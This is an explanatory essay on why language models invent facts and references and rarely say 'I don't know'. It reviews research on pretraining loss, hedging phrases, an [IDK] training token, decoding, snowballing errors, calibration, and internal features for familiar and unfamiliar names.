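The phrase "I don't have access" appears about once in 14 million tokens of the Pile and about once in 1.4 million tokens of the example responses. Some of the uses in the Pile must concern buildings or bank accounts. The preference data include both preferred and rejected responses, so a high count there does not show that developers favoured the phrase.

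Šekrst also measured how the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 completes "As an AI language model, I don't have". Among six candidate words, the base model, pretrained on four trillion tokens, gave "access" 96 per cent of the probability and "feelings" about 0.1 per cent. After further training on 0.65 billion tokens of chosen example dialogues, the model gave "feelings" 25 per cent. This is one sentence in one small model, but it suggests that a model's disclaimers depend heavily on which disclaimers its training text contains.

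A raw count of "I don't know" could mislead, because the phrase is common in novels and song lyrics. The useful figure would be how often it follows a factual question that calls for a date or a name. None of these studies measured that, so the next calculation assumes 1 per cent.

### What abstaining costs a model in pretraining

Suppose that, in contexts that call for a birthday the model hasn't stored, 1 per cent of real texts continue with "I don't know" and 99 per cent give a date. As far as the model can tell, all 365 dates are equally likely. To keep the sums simple, treat the whole response as one choice. If the model abstains with probability a, its average cross-entropy loss in bits is

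0.01 × log₂(1/a) + 0.99 × log₂(365/(1 − a))

| How often the model abstains | Average loss in bits | False dates, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.53 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 8.51 | 98.7% |
| 10% | 8.61 | 89.8% |
| 50% | 9.43 | 49.9% |
| 90% | 11.72 | 10.0% |

The loss is lowest when the model abstains 1 per cent of the time, as often as the text does. Abstaining 90 per cent of the time would prevent about nine out of ten false dates, but it would add 3.2 bits to the average loss. The increase comes from the 99 texts in 100 that contain a date. A model that abstains 90 per cent of the time gives each date about a tenth of the probability it otherwise would, which adds 3.3 bits to the loss on each of those texts.

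Abstaining too rarely raises a model's loss very little. A model that abstains once in a thousand cases has a loss only 0.02 bits above the minimum. Learning the form of a date lowers the loss by 22.7 bits, and almost anything else a model could learn about birthdays would lower it much more than getting the abstention rate right.

The scarcity of "I don't know" matters because a model's best prediction depends on how often the phrase appears in its training text. If it appeared in 90 per cent of these texts, a model would do best to abstain 90 per cent of the time, and its loss would be only 1.32 bits. Adding a few million examples to the corpus would therefore make models abstain more often, but not necessarily on the right questions.

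### The writer's ignorance and the model's

Suppose the training text gives Anna's birthday many times and never gives Ben's. Suppose also that, for any person, half of the writers who mention a birthday give the date and half say they don't know it. The best predictor then abstains half the time for both people. Otherwise, it gives the correct date for Anna and a random one for Ben.

If the share of "I don't know" statements rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the model abstains on Anna's birthday four times in five, although it has the date stored, and still invents a date for Ben one time in five. Adding admissions of ignorance to the text raises both abstention rates, whereas we want the model to abstain only on Ben's birthday.

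A perfect record of which birthdays the model lacked wouldn't help, because half of all new texts about Ben's birthday still give the date, and the model has to predict those too. Under the 50 per cent assumption, the best possible loss on Ben is 5.3 bits, while a model that abstained on him 99 per cent of the time would have a loss of 7.6 bits. Pretraining therefore penalises the abstentions that would make the model more truthful.

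Kalai and colleagues' arbitrary-facts theorem allows each question to have its own share of "I don't know" answers in the training text. The lower bound on errors holds however large that share is.

If a very large corpus has a singleton rate of 20 per cent and no abstentions, adding one "I don't know" for every existing example doubles the number of examples. The number of singletons stays the same because it excludes abstentions, so the singleton rate falls to 10 per cent, and the bound on false responses falls with it. But a calibrated model now gives a date only half the time, and about a fifth of the dates it gives are false, as before.

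A model that abstained on every missing fact and answered everything else would make no errors. Under the theorem, such a model's miscalibration, δ, must be at least about as large as the singleton rate. The model would give no probability to the real answers that further text would contain about the missing facts, and ordinary pretraining would correct that.

A writer's ignorance and a model's ignorance partly overlap. Few people know a particular dentist's birthday and few texts contain it, so writers may admit ignorance more often about obscure people than about Einstein. A model could learn this pattern and abstain somewhat more on unfamiliar names. But a forum user may not know a date that appears in every encyclopedia, and a specialist may write confidently about an article that the model saw twice and failed to store.

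### How people actually use uncertain phrases

Phrases of doubt aren't reliable evidence of the writer's ignorance. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted such phrases in the part of the Pile that comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and found that people hedged more when answering questions than when asking them. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. The confident phrases "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 104 times per million words in answers and 280 times in questions.

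Reading samples of the posts helped explain the difference. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error" to admit that they couldn't find the error. People answering often used "I think" to give instructions politely. "100%" expressed complete certainty in only 3 of 100 sampled posts, while 44 used it with a negation, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

Zhou and colleagues also inserted 50 such phrases before the answer in trivia prompts for GPT-3. The model's accuracy averaged 47 per cent after uncertain phrases and 40 per cent after confident ones. On one set of questions, it got 42 per cent right after "I'm certain it's" and 56 per cent right after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". GPT-4 showed a smaller gap in the same direction. The researchers suspect the models imitate how people use these phrases, so a hedge signals that an answer is coming. This explanation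 fits the counts, but they did not test it by training models on altered text.

More recent models show some of the same dependence on text. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, found that news articles, books, Reddit comments and scientific papers use different expressions of certainty and doubt. They asked six commercial models questions on a range of subjects. Expressions that were common in the texts tended to be common in the models' responses, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. This evidence is indirect, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the models were trained on those texts, and some phrases are common everywhere in English.

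### Base models in three languages

A base model offers a more direct test, because no later training has taught it to express doubt. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter base model from scratch on Classical Chinese, the written language of Chinese scholarship and government until the early twentieth century. The corpus of 1.56 billion tokens includes histories, Confucian and Buddhist works, medical texts and several hundred thousand poems. The researchers removed all English letters and Arabic numerals, so the model had never seen a chatbot's disclaimer. But Classical Chinese has many of its own phrases for ignorance, such as "not known" and "never heard of".

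They first tested whether the model's probabilities differ for real and invented history. They wrote 92 prompts in each of three groups:

- real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi
- invented events, such as an emperor sending the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire
- real events with an invented addition, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying

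For each prompt they calculated the perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss per token in bits. Higher perplexity means the text was less predictable to the model. The averages were 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones and 132.8 for mixed ones, or roughly 5.0, 6.2 and 7.1 bits per token. The complete prompts about real events appeared at most once in the training text, so the model wasn't just reciting them.

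Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the model has an internal signal of what it doesn't know seems too strong. They measured the perplexity of their own prompts, not of answers the model might give, and a flying machine would be surprising in any dynastic history, whether or not the model had learned anything about Su Shi. The scores for real and invented events also overlap. A prompt about a star that fell to earth and became a giant had a perplexity of 21.7, lower than the 27.1 for one of Li Jing's real campaigns. Invented history has higher perplexity on average, but classifying a single prompt by its perplexity would often give the wrong result.

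The researchers then asked the model questions, took 30 to 50 responses to each, and counted phrases of uncertainty. They compared the results with those from four English GPT-2 models, trained on web pages, and three Japanese models from the company rinna, trained on Wikipedia and other web text. None of the models had post-training. In the table, the perplexity ratio is the average for invented events divided by the average for real ones. The last two columns show how often responses contained a phrase of uncertainty for questions within and outside the range of the training text.

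| Model | Parameters | Perplexity ratio | Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
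| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The Classical Chinese model used phrases of uncertainty more than twice as often on questions it had some basis for answering than on questions it had no basis for answering. Chen and colleagues trace this to court etiquette. In the histories, an official often begins a reply to the emperor with "This foolish minister does not know" and then answers at length. The model reproduces the formula when a question resembles those exchanges. Questions about modern subjects don't resemble them, so the model answers without expressing uncertainty. When asked about the internet, for example, it wrote about manufacturing quotas in the style of Qing dynasty officials.

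The difference between 8.3 and 3.5 per cent comes from seven saved copies of one model at successive stages of training. These aren't independent, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Whatever the model learned about history over this period had no visible effect on how often it expressed doubt. The perplexity ratio on a small set of prompts rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while the rate of uncertain phrases on unknown questions stayed between about 2 and 8 per cent with no upward trend.

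The English and Japanese tests were small. The GPT-2 models answered 10 known and 20 unknown questions, and the Japanese models answered five of each, with 30 responses per question. For a Japanese model, 0.7 per cent is one response out of 150. Only GPT-2 XL hedged more on unknown questions than on known ones. The difference was well within chance, but a test this small could easily miss a modest real tendency. When given "The population of Mars is approximately", GPT-2 XL continued with 6.6 billion people and a population density.

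Counting set phrases is also a crude way to detect doubt. It misses unusual wordings and counts a minister's polite formula as an admission of ignorance. Still, no model in the study showed a clear tendency to express more doubt where its knowledge was weaker. The Japanese results also fit the idea that encyclopedia writers rarely state what they don't know.

Chen and colleagues expect bigger base models to behave the same way, but this is a guess, since the largest model here is hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3. *AbstentionBench* (2025) offers some support. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining across its 20 tests, though the models it covers were post-trained.

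### A token for the model's own errors

A model would be better at abstaining when it should if the training signal came from its own mistakes instead of from what people wrote. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, did this by adding a special token, [IDK], to a model's vocabulary and changing the loss. They continued pretraining existing base models on ordinary text from the Pile, with no labels or question-and-answer pairs.

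At each position, the software compares the token that the model considers most probable with the token that comes next in the text. If the two are the same, it applies the usual loss plus a penalty, −log(1 − p([IDK])), which discourages the model from using [IDK] where it would have been right. If they differ, the software divides the target between the real token and [IDK]. The share that goes to [IDK] is

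λ = ½ × (1 − p(real token) / p(most probable token))

Suppose the text continues with "March", but the model gave "July" a probability of 0.60 and "March" 0.03. Then λ is 0.475, and the model trains towards a probability of 0.525 for "March" and 0.475 for [IDK]. If the model had spread its probability more evenly, with 0.10 for "July" and 0.08 for "March", λ would be only 0.10. But λ grows once [IDK] is the most probable token, because the formula then compares the real token with [IDK]. With 0.30 for [IDK] and 0.06 for "March", λ is 0.40.

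The factor of one half keeps the share for [IDK] from exceeding the real token's share. Without this limit and the penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, after training it on a billion tokens with the new loss. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. The original model never abstains, so both equal its accuracy.

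| Test | Accuracy before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 71.1% | 40.6% |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% | 88.5% | 65.5% |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8% | 72.0% | 44.3% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.0% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA, the model answered as many questions correctly as before, while its false answers fell from 48 to about 20 per cent of all questions. On PopQA, false answers fell further, from 64.5 to about 6 per cent, but the model also lost over two-fifths of its correct answers. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a false answer does.

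When the researchers trained Mistral-7B on the same billion tokens with the ordinary loss, its accuracy hardly changed, so the gains did not come from the additional text. The original model already seems to have contained much of the information needed to abstain. One comparison method samples several answers from the unmodified model, groups those with similar meanings, and abstains if no group contains more than half of them. Its precision was within 4 percentage points of the [IDK] model's on every test except PopQA, where it was 9 points lower. This method takes more computation per question because it generates several responses instead of one.

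The model lost little fluency. On three summarisation datasets, a standard score for overlap with human summaries fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points, from starting values between 14 and 37. The software ignored the [IDK] token during this test, so the scores indicate that the model could still write well, but they don't measure how abstentions would affect its text.

The method failed on the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. They initially gave [IDK] a probability so close to zero that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous and disrupted training. At its worst, the 160-million-parameter model predicted no tokens correctly. The models for which the method worked still made errors. Of 200 incorrect responses from the modified Mistral-7B, 137 repeated the original model's wrong answer and 18 replaced a correct one.

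A wrong prediction also doesn't always reflect a missing fact. Several words could reasonably follow "So long and thanks for", so a model that favours "the" when the text has "all" doesn't lack any knowledge. The changed loss still treats this error like a wrong birthday. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names, where an error is more likely to be factual.

They also started from models that could already predict text well, partly because the loss depends on reasonable probabilities and partly because training a competitive model from scratch would have cost too much. They left the use of [IDK] throughout pretraining to future work. The results could be quite different, because a new model is wrong about nearly everything and would first learn to predict [IDK] even for ordinary grammar.

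Later work has mostly taught abstention after pretraining, as an overview in *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) shows. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "supervised abstention pretraining" can make models abstain more often when they should. Despite its name, this method appears to train models on prepared examples alongside a reward for abstaining, rather than change how they learn from their original corpus.

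*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) comes closer to matching "I don't know" to a model's own gaps. The researchers invented facts and controlled how many different wordings of each one a model saw. For facts the model saw in few wordings or none, they changed the answers in the training questions to "I don't know". This required invented facts, because the model might already have learned real ones in pretraining. For real birthdays and references, a developer would first have to find out what the model has stored.

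## Why nothing in generation checks the answer

A chatbot without search writes a reference token by token, just as it writes any other text. Whatever the model has stored about real articles can affect the reference only through the probabilities of individual tokens. If it has stored nothing suitable, it still produces a complete reference.

### Writing one reference

In the honeybee example, the model has learned the conventions of references but no individual article. Suppose a user asks for an article and the model has already written "One useful article is". The software keeps running the network, picking a token and appending it. The table shows some of these rounds. The reference and the percentages are invented, and each choice is shown as one round, although a long word or a journal title would take several.

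| The text so far ends with | What the probabilities favour | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One useful article is | many surnames, none above 3% | Keller |
| Keller | a comma, 97% | , |
| Keller, M. ( | about 40 years, none above 6% | 2006 |
| (2006). | many opening words, none above 10% | Landmark |
| Landmark learning in | "honeybees", 60% | honeybees |
| honeybees. | a few journals on animal behaviour, 10–20% each | *Animal Behaviour* |

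Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, define generation in a way that amounts to this rule for each round:

r̂ᵢ ~ LM( · ; p, r̂₁ … r̂ᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the prompt, r̂ᵢ is the i-th token of the response, and ~ means that the software picks the token at random according to the model's probabilities. The network receives only the prompt and the tokens already written. Neither this rule nor any later step checks the reference against a catalogue of publications. Generation stops when the software picks the end token, whether or not Keller's article exists.

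During training, the tokens before the one being predicted always come from a real document, a method called teacher forcing. A surname at the start of a reference therefore nearly always belonged to someone who had written a real article, and the model learned to predict a title that such a person would write. In generation, the model picked "Keller" at random from some 200 names, but it processes the name exactly as it would a genuine one and fits the title and journal to it.

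Software could delete "Keller" and try again, but ordinary generation only adds tokens. A model can write a correction afterwards, and models that reason before answering can reconsider a reference in their draft. Extra reasoning made GPT-5.5's references more accurate. But the model generates the draft token by token, just as it does the answer, and without search it has no outside record to consult.

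### What temperature can and cannot change

Decoding settings change only how the software chooses each token. With the best-known setting, temperature (t), the software raises each probability to the power 1/t, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

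Suppose the model has to supply the year for each of two articles. It has learned the first fairly well and gives the right year a probability of 70 per cent and three wrong years 10 per cent each. It hasn't learned the second, so it gives one wrong year 10 per cent and 18 other years, including the right one, 5 per cent each.

| Temperature | Learned article: right year | Unlearned article: right year | Unlearned article: favoured wrong year |
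|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 5.2% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 70% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 4.5% | 18% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature helps with the first article because the most probable year is the right one. With the second, it only makes the model repeat the same wrong year more often.

Two other settings, top-k and nucleus sampling, remove improbable tokens before the software picks one. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total. These filters stop the software from occasionally picking a verb where a surname belongs, but a plausible wrong surname such as "Keller" would pass both.

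Greedy decoding can miss a reference even when the model has learned it. Suppose "Smith" has a probability of 5 per cent as the first surname, but no single reference has more than a 1 per cent chance of following it. "Okafor" has a probability of 4 per cent, and the rest of a real article's reference follows it 90 per cent of the time. The complete Okafor reference has a probability of 3.6 per cent and the most likely Smith reference only 0.05 per cent, yet greedy decoding starts with "Smith" and the model then invents the rest. Beam search keeps several partial texts and compares their total probabilities, so it could find Okafor's article. But it ranks candidates by probability, and if the model has learned no suitable article, every candidate is an invention.

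### Errors that follow an early commitment

The Okafor example raises the question of whether writing from left to right causes some hallucinations by itself. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, argue that it does. They gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college
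- whether a list of 12 flights connects two cities

GPT-4 gave yes or no as its first token 96 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT 98 per cent. On average, 17 per cent of GPT-4's answers and 40 per cent of ChatGPT's were right. After a wrong answer, the models always wrote a justification. For example, GPT-4 stated that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a separate session whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 answered correctly. Tested this way, GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67 per cent.

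These percentages may partly reflect a model's bias toward one answer. All the questions in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that leaned toward the wrong answer would do far worse than random guessing. The correct verdict on a false claim was always no, so a general tendency to answer no would raise the rejection rates.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models made no errors about senators, at most 10 per cent about primes and at most 30 per cent about flights. The stored facts were the same, so missing knowledge can't have caused the earlier errors. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't search through a state's senators before producing a single "yes". Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 or 0.9 left the error rates about as high.

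Working step by step did not stop the snowballing. In about 95 per cent of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a claim that it correctly identified as false when prompted separately.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in long factual answers by Qwen3 models, splitting the answers into single claims and checking each one. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. That model's claims were unsupported 29 per cent of the time after a supported claim, which implies about 50 per cent after an unsupported one.

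Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, so some of this clustering would occur even if no error caused another. Chakrabarti therefore also adjusted a model's token probabilities during generation wherever it diverged strongly from a more capable model. Unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35 to 74 per cent. However, the adjustment used the stronger model's probabilities, which may have supplied knowledge the weaker model lacked.

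On one test in Chakrabarti's study, the 32-billion-parameter model was much more accurate than the smallest model throughout a response, although it deteriorated faster. The share of its claims that were unsupported rose from 11 per cent at the start of a response to 28 per cent by the end, while the smallest model's share rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is therefore broader than the study's figures support.

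### The reply from the chain rule

Kalai and Vempala accept that committing to each token early may cause errors in transformers, whose computation is limited, but they deny that next-token training is a statistical cause of hallucination. Training on tokens minimises the same loss as training on whole documents, by the chain rule of probability, and next-token probabilities can express any distribution over documents, including one with no false statements.

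False references come from the probabilities a model has learned, not from picking one token at a time. Suppose real text contained only two references, one by Adams that made up 75 per cent of cases and one by Baker that made up the rest. An ideal next-token predictor would start with "Adams" three times in four and then give all its probability to the title of Adams's article, so it would complete every surname correctly. If a model instead spread its probability over a million invented references, picking a whole reference at once from that distribution would give a false result just as often as picking one token at a time.

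Kalai and colleagues consider openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on", which a model that lacks the date has no valid way to continue. They attribute the resulting errors to fitting the distribution of the text. In their view, writing one token at a time is statistically no more relevant than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

Both papers set computation aside. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the omission with a printer, which can output a book one word at a time, in order and in a single pass, although writing the book took many revisions. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose questions that need more computation than one token allows, so the theory does not contradict their results. The chain rule shows that writing in a different order would not supply a birthday the model doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that a model can also write falsehoods it would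 reject if asked about them separately. Missing knowledge is enough to explain an invented birthday. An invented reference may involve both missing knowledge and an early wrong word, since the model might have gone on to cite an article it had stored if it had written a different surname.

### Whether next-token training teaches planning

Critics often argue that small errors add up. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token response contains at least one error 87 per cent of the time, since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13. This calculation assumes that only one response is right and that every token is equally risky, and neither is true of ordinary prose. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider the argument only a partial criticism because a model with accurate token probabilities may have learned the right plan and merely failed to carry it out. A program that detects errors and backtracks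 could then correct its mistakes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan find a deeper problem in training. In their test task, several paths lead outwards from a central point. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the end of one path, and the model has to write that path from the centre. The first step is hard because the model must trace the path back from its end. Every later step only requires finding the link that starts at the previous point, and teacher forcing always supplies that point. Models learned this shortcut and never learned to choose the first step. They call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

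Later work narrows the claim. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that models of the usual design can represent a solution, but leaves open whether teacher forcing can teach them one. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that next-token training does no better than guessing between two paths, at 50 per cent accuracy, while training to predict several tokens at once succeeds. When the researchers changed the task so that the shortcut no longer worked, models trained on next-token prediction began to learn planning too. The failure therefore depends on the shortcut, and does not show that next-token training can never teach planning.

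A model may learn a similar shortcut for references. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) discusses a task in which a model names two children and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first, even though it is written last. The paper argues that next-token training instead teaches the model to predict the second child from the first. Similarly, a person citing an article has it in mind before writing the author's name, while a model can learn to predict a plausible title from the name. The experiments did not involve references, so this is only an analogy.

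Large models sometimes plan words in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They traced its features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. When the model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Suppressing these features changed how the line ended. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they examined. A model that writes one word after another can therefore still plan ahead, but a title it plans in advance can be just as false as one it improvises.

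### Agreement between repeated answers

A model's probabilities often contain information about whether its answer is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) was an early demonstration. The researchers had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, called P(True). The estimates were useful on a range of tasks, and they improved when the prompt also showed the model several of its other answers to the same question. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they knew the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". These predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where they were poorly calibrated.

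*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measures a model's confidence from repeated answers rather than by asking the model to state it. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. By this measure, base models that answered directly were well calibrated even on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions selected to be hard for earlier OpenAI models.

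If a calibrated base model were asked 50 times for a birthday it had not stored, its answers would be scattered over the calendar. The most common date would usually appear only two or three times, so the measured confidence would be 4 to 6 per cent. If the model were asked for Einstein's birthday instead, almost all 50 answers would agree.

The paper extends the argument for a small δ to explain why a loss that scores single tokens would produce calibrated meanings. Suppose a model is right only 60 per cent of the time when 70 per cent of its answers agree. It could lower its loss by making every wording of the favoured answer a little less probable. But it would have to start this adjustment at the first token, before it had written any answer, so the network needs some advance estimate of how its answers will be distributed.

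The researchers tested this by adding a small trainable component to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained it to predict, from a school mathematics question alone, which final answers the model would give and how often. When the component predicted these answers well, the model tended to be well calibrated. When the model reasoned step by step, its final answer was harder to predict and its calibration was worse. The full explanation combines a proof with some plausible assumptions, but its predictions matched the experiments.

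The information is spread over many samples, however, and a user normally sees only one.

### Questioning a model about its own references

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues used agreement between answers to detect false references. They asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each exact title. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 47 per cent of its titles, the lowest rate of the six models, and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had the highest rate, at 77 per cent.

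The researchers then asked each model direct and indirect questions about the titles it had generated. For the direct question, they asked ten times whether the work existed. For the indirect question, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote it, then had the same model judge how much the three author lists overlapped. The idea came from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare their accounts. A model should name the same authors each time if it has stored the reference, and different ones if it is inventing them.

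With GPT-4, the indirect method scored a real title higher than an invented one about 88 per cent of the time, and the best direct question did about as well. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither was effective on the smallest models.

As a rough calculation, 88 per cent is consistent with a filter that removes four-fifths of the invented titles and wrongly removes one-fifth of the real ones. GPT-4 invented 468 of its 1,000 titles. The filter would leave about 94 of these and 426 real ones, so 18 per cent of the remaining list would be false. It would also remove 106 real titles.

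Some invented references pass the test because the model names the same authors each time. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also reject a real title if the model has stored the title but not its authors. This should be common, since author lists are among the fields models recall worst.

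Agrawal and colleagues suggest that hallucination is partly a problem of generation, because the same model can reject many of its inventions when questioned differently. This holds for detecting false titles, but rejecting a false title does not supply a real one. They describe their methods as only partially reliable and impractically expensive. The study used about 6.6 million tokens and cost $412 at 2023 prices.

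### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Repeated questioning is a way to estimate a model's uncertainty from its outputs. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for that uncertainty inside the network. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoders had been trained on the base versions of Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

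The researchers asked these base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. One of the unknown-name features was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers, so the network represents whether a name is familiar well before it produces the next token.

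The researchers then changed the strength of these features in the chat versions of the models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's influence made refusals much rarer. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer about.

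These features also affect recall. Some parts of the attention mechanism carry facts from a name to the place where the model writes its answer, and they gave the name less weight when the "unknown" feature was strong. The interventions were very large, about twice the network's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model. But strengthening random features did not have the same effect on refusals.

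Pretraining thus seems to produce a signal for unfamiliar names, which later training can connect to refusals.

### A default refusal and how it misfires

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat template, so that it would continue the text like a base model, and it added "pickleball". When they asked about Batkin's sport in the normal chat layout, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Both tests used the post-trained model, so the comparison shows how much the chat layout matters but is only indirect evidence about a true base model.

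In the chat layout, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, which then outweighs the features that favour naming a sport. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model produces "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

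The same circuit helps explain a false reference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name one by Joshua Batson, an author of the study. Several of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy's name and partly suppressed the refusal. When the researchers strongly inhibited those features, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

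The circuit responds to whether the name is familiar, but the question requires a particular fact about the person. Refusing is right for Batson, whose name is unfamiliar and whose papers the model has not stored. Karpathy's name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model has stored his papers poorly, so it writes the likeliest title for a well-known deep learning researcher. Invented references may therefore be a particular risk for people who are famous enough to be recognised but whose publications the model has stored poorly.

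This is one detailed case in one model, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge their method's limits. It gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the interventions had to be strong. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so the circuit they describe is incomplete.

### Why a signal does not lead to abstention by itself

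A chat model can contain a signal of a likely error and still give the wrong answer. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on the chat version of an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using only questions it had answered rather than declined. Before each answer began, they measured a feature that is also active on text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones in 73 per cent of comparisons, but this signal was too weak, or not connected in the right way, to prevent the wrong answers.

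Asking a model whether it is sure does not reliably reveal the signal either. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a name, it favoured "yes" even for unknown names. The model's internal distinction between known and unknown names had only a slight effect on its answer.

When the software picks one token, it discards the rest of the distribution, and the base model's uncertainty is lost. For the model to abstain when it is uncertain, something would have to measure the spread of probabilities, compare it with a threshold and raise the probability of "I don't know". Next-token training rewards this only as often as writers abstain in similar contexts. In the assistants studied here, post-training had built a link between uncertainty and abstention, but it depended largely on whether a name was familiar.

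The signal can also fade as a false statement grows longer. Chakrabarti found that a model's uncertainty about the next token rose sharply when it began an unsupported claim, then halved within one token. Its disagreement with a more capable model took three to five tokens to halve. A method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers also scored later false claims 28 to 34 per cent lower than the first one, and there were nearly four times as many of these later claims.

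In the honeybee example, no surname had a probability above 3 per cent, but "honeybees" had a probability of 60 per cent after "Landmark learning in". The later tokens were more probable because the earlier ones had narrowed the options. A program that checked only the later tokens would find little sign that the author was invented.

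## What later training does to guessing and abstention

After pretraining, a model contains some information about which facts it lacks, but it has had little training to abstain when a fact is missing. Post-training can teach it to abstain, but can also make guessing worse, because the people who write the example answers and set the rewards can't easily see which facts the model has stored.

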